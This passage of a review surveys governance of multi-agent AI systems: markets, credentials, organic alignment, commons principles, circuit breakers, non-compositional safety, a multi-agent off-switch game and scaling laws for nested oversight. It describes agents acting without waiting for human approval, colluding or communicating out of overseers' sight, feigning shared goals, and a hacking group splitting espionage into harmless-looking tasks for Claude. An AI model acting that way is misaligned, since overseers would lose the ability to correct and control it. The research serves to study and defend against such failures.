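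Other rules charge agents for harm that ordinary prices leave out. Agents that fill a shared database with repetitive material make it less useful for everyone, so Tomašev and colleagues would charge more for an entry that is 95% redundant than for a new one. A tiny tax on each interaction could discourage floods of quote requests. They also note that safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, which could let agents without those checks undercut safer ones. They propose certifying safe agents, in the hope that buyers will pay extra for certification.

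Circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity looks dangerous. They might start by limiting one fast-moving agent and escalate to pausing all inessential activity. Since agents could learn to stay just below a known threshold, Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping some triggers secret and changing them over time. They also propose dividing the market into nested sub-markets, so that an agent that runs code, for example, would have to go through a monitored gateway to reach an agent that holds data.

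Prices, reputations, working partnerships and the network's collective abilities emerge from the agents, but people or their software impose nearly all the safeguards. Even reputation needs an operator to verify identities and decide which behaviour counts against an agent. The result resembles a regulated stock exchange more than a self-organising society. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in this, since regulating visible transactions may be easier than aligning the hidden workings of one powerful model. That advantage disappears if agents coordinate outside the sandbox or in messages that overseers cannot read.

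Central enforcement also gives companies or groups of agents a reason to seize control of it. Whoever controls the identity register or the overseers could switch off the safeguards or use them against others. The layers protect against this only if their failures are uncorrelated, so overseers, judges and traders should not all run on the same model.

The design would fail if agents colluded undetected, gained dangerous abilities that the monitors missed, or acted outside the sandbox without approval. It would also fail if the market were no safer than one with simpler rules. Nobody has tested the whole design, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of its measures still need development, so it belongs in the first grade of testing.

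Researchers have begun to study some forms of coordination without a central controller. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) compares mechanisms in a simulated marketplace, but uses only one model, DeepSeek-V3, and one run per condition. *Diagon* (2026) provides a test market in which agents bid for one another's tasks and build up payment histories. *BazaarBench* (2026) runs 100 trading agents for 30 simulated days, then changes the model behind 20 of them and continues for another week. It records six kinds of safety failure.

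*The Market Is the Reward* (2026) recommends that researchers vary the market as well as the traders, repeat results with different populations, and publish cases where fixed rules or non-market methods do better. Comparisons with these alternatives would be especially useful here because a sandboxed economy is complex to build, and a spending limit and a list of approved suppliers might work as well.

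### Polycentric governance in open environments

Unlike a sandbox, the open internet has no operator. Reid and colleagues see two ways for an organisation to let agents work there. It can restrict an agent so tightly that a hostile stranger could do little with it, or it can give the agent more freedom and have it take part in polycentric governance, where no single body is in charge. To take part, the agent must connect to trusted infrastructure, find others that follow the same voluntary standards, and verify that they do.

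Suppose the manufacturer's agent finds an unknown bolt seller. The seller's agent presents a verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement that it acts for a particular company. The manufacturer's agent checks the signature, looks up the seller's record with a reputation service, and places a small first order. The credential doesn't show whether the seller's agent is honest, so the manufacturer still has to treat that agent as possibly hostile.

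The technical standards for such credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues them to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by automatically issuing free security certificates. Credentials are also hard to revoke, because no central service can notify everyone that one is no longer valid. Existing systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents.

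Reputation systems are harder still, because one party can create many identities and use them to praise itself, which is called a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people. One person may have good reasons to run many agents, but a reputation system that counted each of them as an independent reviewer would be easy to fool. A reputation system needs to link agents to verified owners and reward honest criticism, and as of August 2026 none in use did either.

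Working systems for identifying agents exist on a smaller scale. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets merchants and banks recognise when an agent is making a purchase for a cardholder. But Agent Pay is closer to federated governance than to an open environment, because the card network sets terms for everyone on it.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that agents on the open internet form a society only if they share rules, and that platforms should provide those rules. Baronchelli thinks the most likely outcome is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer to divide powers among different institutions. The practical test he proposes is whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to remedy the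 harm.

In this design, standards spread through emergent coordination, while each firm imposes limits on its own agents. Polycentric governance would fail Baronchelli's test if no institution were responsible for the manufacturer's problem. It would also fail if impostors could pass its checks, or if so few agents joined that those outside it set the terms. Nobody can yet test the full arrangement because much of the shared infrastructure is missing, including any way to halt a failure spreading across several platforms at once.

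### Organic alignment

Organic alignment aims to change what agents want, whereas markets and credentials change what they gain from good conduct. The idea is closely associated with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who started the company Softmax with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin to pursue it.

Softmax's *scaling alignment* (April 2025) holds that "all alignment between individuals is a matter of shared fundamental goals." Organic alignment happens when individuals that depend on one another adopt their group's flourishing as a goal. The company's main example is the body, where liver and muscle cells do different jobs but share the deeper goal of keeping the organism well, and together form a new individual. Softmax says families, teams and nations align in a similar way.

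Softmax contrasts organic alignment with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI follows rules or a person's orders. Hierarchies fail when the rules or the person at the top are wrong, and a smarter subordinate makes that more likely. They therefore work best when the AI is weak and least in need of control. Softmax argues that under organic alignment, a smarter agent should be better at keeping itself aligned. Shear also has moral doubts about control. In *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* (2025), an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he and Séb Krier, a co-author of *Distributional AGI Safety*, discussed whether controlling AIs that have their own values could drift towards slavery.

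The plan is to train agents together in simple game worlds until small groups learn to align. Each group would then act as a larger agent and learn to align with other groups, and the process would repeat at larger scales until it included humans. If this worked, the manufacturer's sales agent might decline to exploit a shortage because it cares about the health of the whole supply chain, even when no rule or penalty applies.

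The criticism of hierarchy is somewhat persuasive, especially where supervisors are less capable than the agents they check. The case for organic alignment is weaker. Intelligence helps an agent stay aligned only if the agent already shares the goal. Otherwise, it may help the agent pretend to share it. Cells in a body also share nearly all their genes and mostly cannot survive outside it, whereas AI agents and humans have no such ties. Shear has likened failures of organic alignment to cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment to coups.

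A shared goal also does not settle who belongs to the group. Sales agents that cared about each other's flourishing would be well suited to forming a cartel. A commenter on *alignment first intelligence later* raises a more extreme worry, that AIs might come to see humans as parasites on the larger whole, and could find no answer from Softmax.

Softmax created the Alignment League Benchmark, a set of games for testing how well agents cooperate with other AIs and with people. In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, Softmax gives each team a collective score so that its members have to cooperate. Because the designers supply this shared goal, a high score shows that agents can work together towards it, but not that they would adopt such a goal if their individual rewards conflicted. Softmax has since replaced *cogames*, the benchmark's software, with Coworld, and Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat*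 invites people to enter agents in competitive leagues.

Organic alignment would fail if agents stopped cooperating once they could gain by cheating, or if groups that were aligned internally turned against outsiders. A harder test than a team score would be to give some agents a private reward for betraying their group, add newcomers who have nothing to offer it, and observe whether the agents keep cooperating and how they treat the newcomers.

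## What human institutions can show

Both kinds of design draw support from human societies. Softmax compares aligned agents to families and nations, *Governance by Design* takes its principles from communities that share a resource, and the sandboxed economy has circuit breakers like those of stock exchanges. Human institutions have existed long enough for researchers to count their failures as well as their successes. Whether the results apply to AI agents depends on why the institutions worked.

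### Communities that govern themselves

A fisher who takes an extra catch keeps all the gain, while everyone who uses the fishery shares the loss. Until the 1980s, many scholars therefore presumed that users could not organise to protect a shared resource, and recommended government control or private ownership. Ostrom (1990) compared places where users had tried to govern themselves, including mountain meadows in Japan and Switzerland, water projects in the Philippines and California, and fisheries in Canada and Turkey. Some of these institutions were stable, and others failed.

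Ostrom first looked for specific rules that always worked, but she found none and turned to broader principles (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009, *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?*). For example, one village might limit the fishing season and another the size of nets, but in both, the fishers might help write the limits and watch for people who break them.

Members of the successful communities kept order without a state or a market to run them, by agreeing on rules, monitoring one another and punishing violations. *When "Agentic" Goes Rogue* cites Ostrom's work as a reason not to expect coordination among AI agents to arise naturally from interaction. It argues that agents need explicit roles, norms and protocols, much as drivers need lanes and signals. Ostrom's cases therefore give more support to designs that shape the agents' environment than to designs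 that leave agents to sort things out.

### Counting the cases

Twenty years after Ostrom's book, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 91 later studies, most of them about forests, fisheries or irrigation. They split three of the eight principles in two, making eleven, and drew 77 cases from the detailed studies. For each case they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and whether it met each principle, leaving a blank where the evidence was missing or unclear.

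A case supports a principle if the community succeeded with the feature or failed without it. The last column of the table gives the ratio of supporting to contrary cases.

| Feature | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Supporting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 |
| Clear boundaries of the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 |
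| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 |
| Cheap, local ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 |
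| Government respects users' right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 |
| Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 |

Every principle has at least twice as many supporting cases as contrary ones. Nested enterprises, the principle that nested governance borrows, has the weakest support and is the only one not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Most of the failed communities also had nested layers.

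Successful and failed institutions differ much more in whether their monitors are accountable to users than in whether they have monitors. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal that both had hired guards. In one, the households that used the forest paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, users had no part in supervising them, and people were beginning to take too much timber.

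This finding poses a problem for nested governance of AI, where supervisors answer to a higher layer. Making them answer to the agents they supervise would be a mistake, since an agent that could dismiss its supervisor would hardly be supervised. The nearest equivalent is probably to make supervisors answer to the people the agents could harm. In an online marketplace, for instance, buyers could choose and pay the monitor that looks for collusion among sales agents, because sellers profit from collusion.

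The cases also suggest basing the layers of governance on what participants share. Many traditional irrigation systems are organised in levels that match the branching of their canals, so the people who share a stretch of water govern it together. A company could likewise put all the agents that buy from one supplier under the same supervisor, who could then notice 200 orders that are each slightly too large.

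### What the counts leave out

The counts probably overstate how much the principles help. A community becomes a case only if a researcher studies it and describes its rules, so groups that failed to organise are likely to be missing. Each row of the table also uses a different subset of cases, with only 22 for proportional benefits. A researcher describing a collapsed fishery has fewer working rules to report, which could make the link between rules and success look stronger than it is.

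Cox and colleagues may also have introduced bias by following each study author's judgement, since 60 of the 91 studies set out to evaluate Ostrom's principles. This seems a smaller problem, because the 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them about as well.

Reverse causation can also make supervision look harmful. In a study of 95 forest communities in India that Cox and colleagues discuss, forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in poor condition. Similarly, a survey of companies that use AI agents could make supervision appear to cause incidents if companies with riskier agents install more supervisors.

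Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the cases, using three coders for each and a stricter definition of success that also ruled out conflict and distrust. The 39 successful communities had an average of 8.7 of the eleven features, while the 30 failures had 4.3. They conclude that success requires clusters of features and that the presence of any single one is weak evidence of success. Only 27 cases had complete information. Their coding also differed from the earlier coding, so they call for better guidelines.

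If the principles work in clusters, adopting nested layers alone may achieve little. But some of the other principles are hard to apply to AI agents. Letting users help change the rules works well for farmers, but an agent that can change its own spending limit is no longer under control. The right to organise without outside interference raises a similar problem. Both principles make more sense if the "users" are the people and companies that own the agents.

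Cox and colleagues remain unsure whether principles drawn from small communities apply to larger systems. They also note evidence that contact with outside markets can weaken local cooperation, and agents trading across the internet have that contact from the start.

### The flash crash

Financial markets resemble groups of AI agents more closely than fishing villages do, because automated programs do much of the trading. On 6 May 2010, interactions between such programs and human traders helped cause the flash crash, a sudden fall in US share prices.

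*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. That rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers.

During the flash crash, trading volume was high while real demand was disappearing. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, began passing the same contracts among themselves. In about 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By 2:45:28, buy orders had dropped to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

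An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The trouble continued in individual shares and funds, where over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

No trading program had to malfunction to cause the crash. The selling program followed its instructions, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. Together with slower market makers, they never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Testing each program by itself would probably have missed the danger, which lay in how the programs affected one another.

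### Circuit breakers

US markets had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but it did not trigger because it required a 10% fall and the market fell 9%. In June 2010 the SEC, the US securities regulator, approved a pause in trading for any large stock whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes. Erroneous trades could trigger this pause, so exchanges later replaced it with price bands. Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* explains that if trading within the band is impossible for more than 15 seconds, it stops for five minutes.

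In 2012 the SEC also lowered the thresholds for the market-wide circuit breaker to falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. The new breaker first halted trading in March 2020, on four days. Trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped on time, and the markets cancelled about 5,000 options trades that had gone through despite the halts.

It is less clear whether the halts calmed traders. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, is favourable, but the federation represents the exchanges that run the breakers. When the SEC made the rules permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), it found that the halts had worked as designed and did not appear to have done harm, but that the evidence of a calming effect was "not conclusive". An older version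 of the breakers gives some reason for caution, because in October 1997 the market reopened after a 30-minute halt and fell until it triggered a second one.

A marketplace for AI agents could copy this system fairly directly, because its operator could watch prices, stop all trading at once and cancel some trades afterwards. Circuit breakers are harder to apply to agents that write code or send messages, since there is no single number to watch and a leaked file can't be recalled. In an open environment, there is also no one with the authority to halt every agent.

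The five-second pause in 2010 gave people little time to think. During it, traders' programs could submit, change or cancel orders but could not complete trades. The market then reopened with an auction. If the pause helped, it was probably by letting buyers' orders build up. Rules for pausing AI agents may therefore need to specify what happens while the agents wait, because stopping them will not by itself give people time to understand the problem.

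### Holding a group responsible

When a group causes harm even though each member behaved normally, it is hard to say who should be held responsible. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, present an approach from the philosopher Christian List, who helped develop the idea of group agency. List argues that some collectives, such as companies and states, are agents in their own right. To qualify, a group must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment to pursue them. A crowd flowing through a public space does not qualify, even if it moves in patterns that nobody planned.

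By this standard, the manufacturer's purchasing agents might form a group agent if they keep a shared record of stock and work together to supply the factory. Sales agents that independently learn to keep prices high probably would not form one, since each pursues only its own employer's goal. Both sets of agents can do harm, so group agency cannot be the only basis for holding someone responsible.

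List's main interest here is in responsibility gaps, where a company or an AI system causes harm that no particular person can fairly be held responsible for. The law partly closes these gaps for companies by making the company itself liable, so it can owe compensation even if no employee, manager or director is at fault. Some countries also allow criminal charges against it. List offers this as a template for AI but notes that, while courts can take a company's assets, it is not obvious what they could take from a group of AI agents.

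Existing law may be enough for agents under singular governance, because the company that runs them is already a legal person with assets. It is less likely to be enough when agents with different owners cause harm together. Treating the group as a legal person would help victims only if someone had funded it, and it could let the owners avoid liability. Franklin notes that Argentina's government is considering legal status for AI-run companies. Reid and colleagues would instead make an identifiable party answerable for each agent's actions. That is simpler, but courts would still have to divide the blame when no single agent's action was wrong.

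### Where the comparison breaks down

Human institutions rely on facts about people that are not true of AI agents. Reid and colleagues list several differences, and each one weakens a particular kind of control.

Organisations get a second opinion from another person, who has different training and habits. Ten copies of one model may provide little more assurance than one, since they can fail together, and experiments show that agents often behave alike even without being told to. But copies have the advantage that a company can test one thousands of times before deployment and correct them all at once.

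Controls that depend on someone noticing a problem and calling a meeting work less well when events move quickly. Village disputes can wait for an elder, and a company can usually investigate a clerk it suspects of theft before much more money disappears. But in the flash crash, the most frantic trading took seconds. Reid and colleagues conclude that oversight has to rely more on automatic limits.

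Penalties that rise with each offence require someone to recognise repeat offenders. This is hard with AI agents, because an agent may exist for only one task and its owner can start another under a new name. Clear limits on membership, which Ostrom's successful communities nearly always had, are hard to maintain for the same reason.

An agent told to maximise profit may respond to a fee, because the fee lowers its profit. But dismissal and legal liability do not deter an agent as they deter an employee, because an agent has no career or savings to protect. The penalty has to reach the owner, who can then restrict or replace the agent. Cox and colleagues discuss a related argument by Singleton and Taylor that the successful communities worked because their members were vulnerable to one another. A farmer who steals water has to go on living beside the neighbours, but an agent does not depend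 on other agents in this way.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, sees a closer resemblance to human groups. He argues that the OpenAI agents that left each other messages acted as a tribe, sharing commands and using identity badges to exclude impostors. Even if he is right, the agents copied the habits that help a group cooperate, but not the dependence and fear of punishment that help outsiders govern it. Morris considers this alarming.

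### Controls that carry over

Reid and colleagues reply that organisations have long had to coordinate imperfect people and need not start again for AI. They recommend extending familiar controls to agents, including least privilege, separation of duties, audit trails and checks on suppliers. These controls are more likely than punishment to work on AI agents, because they limit what someone can do or record what they have done, whatever their motives.

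Least privilege, which gives each role only the permissions it needs, carries over best from human institutions to AI agents. A purchasing agent without access to the payment system cannot pay a fraudulent supplier, however fast it works or however many copies exist. Software can also enforce the limit more strictly than an office, where a clerk might borrow a colleague's password.

Separation of duties prevents one person from both starting and approving an important action. Among people, it mainly guards against fraud, because two employees would have to conspire to commit it. Two copies of the same model can fail in the same way and let a bad payment through without conspiring, so the approver should be a different model or, better, a fixed rule.

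Audit trails can be more complete for agents than for people, because software can record every message and action. They are useful only if the agents cannot alter them and people can understand them. Reid and colleagues warn that communication between agents can drift into forms that people cannot read. Even a perfect record may not identify a culprit, because harm such as the 200 oversized orders can come from actions that were all permitted.

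## What mathematical models show

Separation of duties divides a dangerous power between agents, so it protects a company only while the agents don't combine their parts. Suppose one of the manufacturer's agents can add accounts to the supplier register but cannot pay anyone, while another can pay any account in the register but cannot edit it. Neither agent can send money to a fraudster by itself, but together they can if the first adds the fraudster's account and the second pays it. Checking each agent separately would have found nothing wrong.

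Within their assumptions, mathematical models can show exactly when groups fail in this way, and when extra supervisors help.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) describes a system as a list of capabilities and a list of rules. Under each rule, an agent or group that holds certain capabilities gains others. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything its holder has after applying the rules until they add nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera proves that two sets can both be safe while their union is unsafe.

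The smallest case has three capabilities and one rule. Let *u*<sub>1</sub> be editing the register, *u*<sub>2</sub> paying registered accounts, and *f* paying an unvetted account, which the company forbids. The rule is that *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> together give *f*.

- The closure of {*u*<sub>1</sub>} is {*u*<sub>1</sub>}, which is safe.
- The closure of {*u*<sub>2</sub>} is {*u*<sub>2</sub>}, which is safe.
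- The closure of {*u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>} is {*u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>, *f*}, which is unsafe.

The failure depends on a rule with two conditions. If every rule had only one, the pair could reach nothing that one of its members couldn't reach alone, and checking each agent separately would be enough. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step needing two or more capabilities at once. Those were ordinary tasks, so the figure measures how common such combinations are but gives little indication of how many are dangerous.

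The mathematics is old, as Spera acknowledges, and security researchers have long studied how harmless permissions combine into harmful ones. The remedy is more useful: pool the capabilities of the whole group and compute the closure of the pool. The computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method.

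Spera also claims that it is computationally hard to recognise a minimal dangerous combination, meaning one that becomes safe if it loses any single capability. This looks wrong, because a program can check quickly by computing the closure of the combination, then repeating the calculation with each capability left out in turn. Listing every minimal combination is hard, though, because their number can grow exponentially.

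The check also needs a complete list of rules. A company can write one for payment permissions, but would struggle to write one for agents that can write new software or persuade a clerk to do something. The closure includes everything a group could do, whether or not it ever would. By that standard, the human staff of most companies are unsafe too, since an accountant and a manager could steal together. The theorem therefore shows that checking every agent individually is not enough to establish that the group is safe, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the risk.

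*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a hacking group that has already exploited the gap by splitting an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate copies of Claude.

### Agents that stop waiting for approval

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible. In the paper's model, this happens because the agents change their behaviour based on what they expect each other to do, even though they do not combine their capabilities.

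They start from an older model of a single agent, which can act, wait for a human to approve the action, or switch itself off. The agent does not know whether the action would help or harm the human. Waiting lets the human allow a good action and block a bad one, but humans make mistakes. Let μ be the value that the agent expects from acting, σ its uncertainty about that value, and β the human's tendency to err. If the agent's uncertainty follows a bell curve, it is willing to wait exactly when

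|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An unsure agent therefore waits, while a confident one acts, or switches itself off if it expects harm. When σ and β are both 1, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Doubling β halves that range, so an overloaded manager who approves cases by reflex would give such an agent less reason to wait.

With several agents, the outcome depends on which combinations of choices are stable. A combination is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if "everyone waits" is an equilibrium and there is no equilibrium in which some agent would rather act or switch off than wait.

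In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each side gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for their governments, and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system should therefore do what it expects the other to do, because waiting yields 6 rather than 4 if the other waits, and acting yields 3 rather than 2 if the other acts. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes, so the pair is not corrigible, although either system would wait if the other switched itself off.

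Rivalry explains that case, but the failure can also occur among agents that all want the same thing. In the later version, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and the agents and their human manager all receive the same profit. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%, and the profit is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The table gives the profit each agent expects, with the first agent's figure first.

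| | Second launches | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the second agent switches off, the first prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), so it is corrigible alone. When the second waits or launches, the first prefers to launch, because waiting would leave the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent has the same incentive to launch if the first launches, and the only stable outcome is that both launch without asking.

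The result in the table holds for a range of values, although its margins are thin and 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5. Under the same formula, launching together is stable whenever each agent values its own campaign at more than 0.3 and the other's at the corresponding negative figure. Either agent alone would still wait at that level of confidence.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that if the value of several actions together is the sum of their separate values, individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group, however many there are. An agent that buys bolts and one that books office cleaners probably come close to meeting this condition. But small departures from addition can break the guarantee. For example, an agent that values its action at 0.4 would wait if it were alone, but a bonus of 0.15 for that action happening together with another agent's would raise the value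 to 0.55, which is past the limit.

A designer could try to keep agents' tasks independent, or reward agents for waiting. But companies have the most reason to make agents work together when the agents' tasks depend on one another.

The proofs for interacting tasks cover two agents and one human. The agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and know each other's fixed beliefs. The human sees the true value of every option but sometimes picks a worse one at random. If the human never erred, waiting would always be at least as good as acting, so the failure requires human error. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had earlier studied a two-player game in which agents can always ask for supervision, but in narrower cases (*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*).

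It is unclear how well this describes language models, which may wait because developers trained them to, not because they compared expected profits. Agents that can communicate might agree to wait, or they might mislead each other. The result shows that a group's corrigibility must be tested separately from that of its members, but it does not show how often real groups would fail such a test.

### A ladder of overseers

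Neither of those models accounts for how capable the supervisor is. A supervisor weaker than the agents it checks may miss what they do, and the people at the top of a hierarchy may eventually be the weakest of all. One proposed answer is nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted AI model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. Each overseer is more capable than the last, whereas the supervisors in the manufacturer's hierarchy could all be equally capable.

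Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a ladder would hold. They treat each check as a game between an overseer and an adversary, and rate the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the gap between the scores:

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>gap/400</sup>)

Here the gap is the adversary's score minus the overseer's. Equal scores give the overseer 50%, and a gap of 400 points gives it 9.1%.

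Each model gets one score as an overseer and another as an adversary, because a model may be better at catching deception than at practising it. Engels and colleagues compared these scores with the models' general ability, measured on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expect a model's score to stay flat while the model is too weak to play at all, then rise in a straight line as general ability increases, and level off once the model plays perfectly. Models that wrote programs for a simple counting game followed roughly this pattern.

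The main experiments used four games. For each game, Engels and colleagues then calculated the chance that a ladder of overseers would succeed when the strongest model was 400 points above the first overseer, using the number of steps that maximized that chance.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of six | 13.5% |
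| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing.

In the games Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped overseers but not adversaries. In Backdoor Code, it helped adversaries more. Stronger models produced more working sabotage, although overseers caught it about as easily as working sabotage from weaker models. The choice of task may therefore matter more than the number of layers. A good oversight task favours the overseer from the start and rewards better overseers more than better adversaries.

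The percentages deserve limited trust. The models in the experiments had Chatbot Arena scores from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so the experiments did not test a gap of 400. All of the models are now old. They behaved deceptively because their prompts told them to, and role-playing an escape is very different from attempting one. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and multiplied the results to get the figures for whole ladders.

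A later paper, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), cites this work but does not test a ladder. It instead proposes a check that has formal guarantees and runs while an agent is in use.

### How many steps to take

All the steps must succeed, so the chance for the whole ladder is the product of the chances at each step. Shorter steps are more likely to succeed, but the ladder needs more of them. The simplified calculation in the table assumes that scores in the game rise point for point with general ability, that steps fail independently, and that the ladder has to climb 400 points in equal steps. In the middle column, overseer and adversary are evenly matched when their general ability is equal. In the last column, the game favours the overseer by 300 points.

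| Steps | Evenly matched game | Overseer has a 300-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 36% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 41% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 38% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 33% |

In the evenly matched game, two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed 5.8% of the time. Adding more steps lowers the overall chance of success, because even a tiny step succeeds only about half the time. With the 300-point advantage, a second step raises the overall chance, but further steps lower it because the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

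Engels and colleagues found the same pattern in their fuller model. When the game favours the adversary at equal ability, a single step appears to be best. When the game overwhelmingly favours the overseer and both sides gain equally from ability, the best number of steps approaches 2.3 times the total gap divided by 400, or about two steps for a gap of 400 and nine for a gap of 1,500.

Adding steps cannot make up for a weak method of oversight. Even with an 800-point advantage, the simplified ladder succeeds at best about 94% of the time. If developers had to build a new ladder for each generation of models, and failures were independent, at least one ladder would probably have failed by the twelfth generation. In practice, failures might not be independent, because an adversary that got past the first overseer would become the next overseer and might help later adversaries through. Multiplying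 probabilities does not account for this.

### How the supervisors connect

Knowing the number of supervisors is also of little use without knowing how they are connected. Suppose a harmful action starts at the bottom of a hierarchy with three layers, and each layer recognises it and reports it upwards 90% of the time. The person at the top hears about the action only if all three layers report it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time, so they miss 27% of such actions. With a fourth layer, they would miss 34%.

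Now suppose the same three supervisors each examine the original action, and any one of them can stop it. The action gets through only if all three miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Each supervisor is still as likely to miss the action as before, but one supervisor's mistake no longer keeps the others from seeing it.

Parallel review doesn't reduce the supervisors' workload, because all three have to examine every action. It also produces more false alarms. If each supervisor wrongly objects to 5% of harmless actions, and they err independently, at least one will object to about 14% of them. A company could use parallel review only for actions that are hard to reverse, and a hierarchy for the rest.

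The figure of 0.1% also assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they run on the same model. If each reviewer still misses 10% of harmful actions, but shares a fifth of those misses with both of the others, then about 2% of harmful actions get through, roughly 20 times as many as before. Even ten reviewers with the same fault would still let 2% through, because they would all miss the same actions.

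### When agents fail together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often agents fail together. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another in each of 18,000 retail and financial tasks. Each agent had a contract, a list of conditions such as applying the refund policy correctly, and ordinary software checked whether the agent had met them. In 6,000 of the tasks, both agents ran on the same small model from Mistral.

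| | Expected if failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Both agents succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |

When either agent failed, both failed 90% of the time. Shared failures help if a task needs both agents to succeed, but they defeat the purpose of using the second agent as a backup. They help in the first case because more of the failures fall on the same tasks, which leaves more tasks free of errors. Multiplying the agents' separate failure rates would make the backup look more than twice as good as it is.

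Part of the overlap could arise because the second agent received the first one's mistakes. But failures were also strongly linked in two other arrangements where the agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's output. Some of the overlap may also arise because some tasks are hard for any model.

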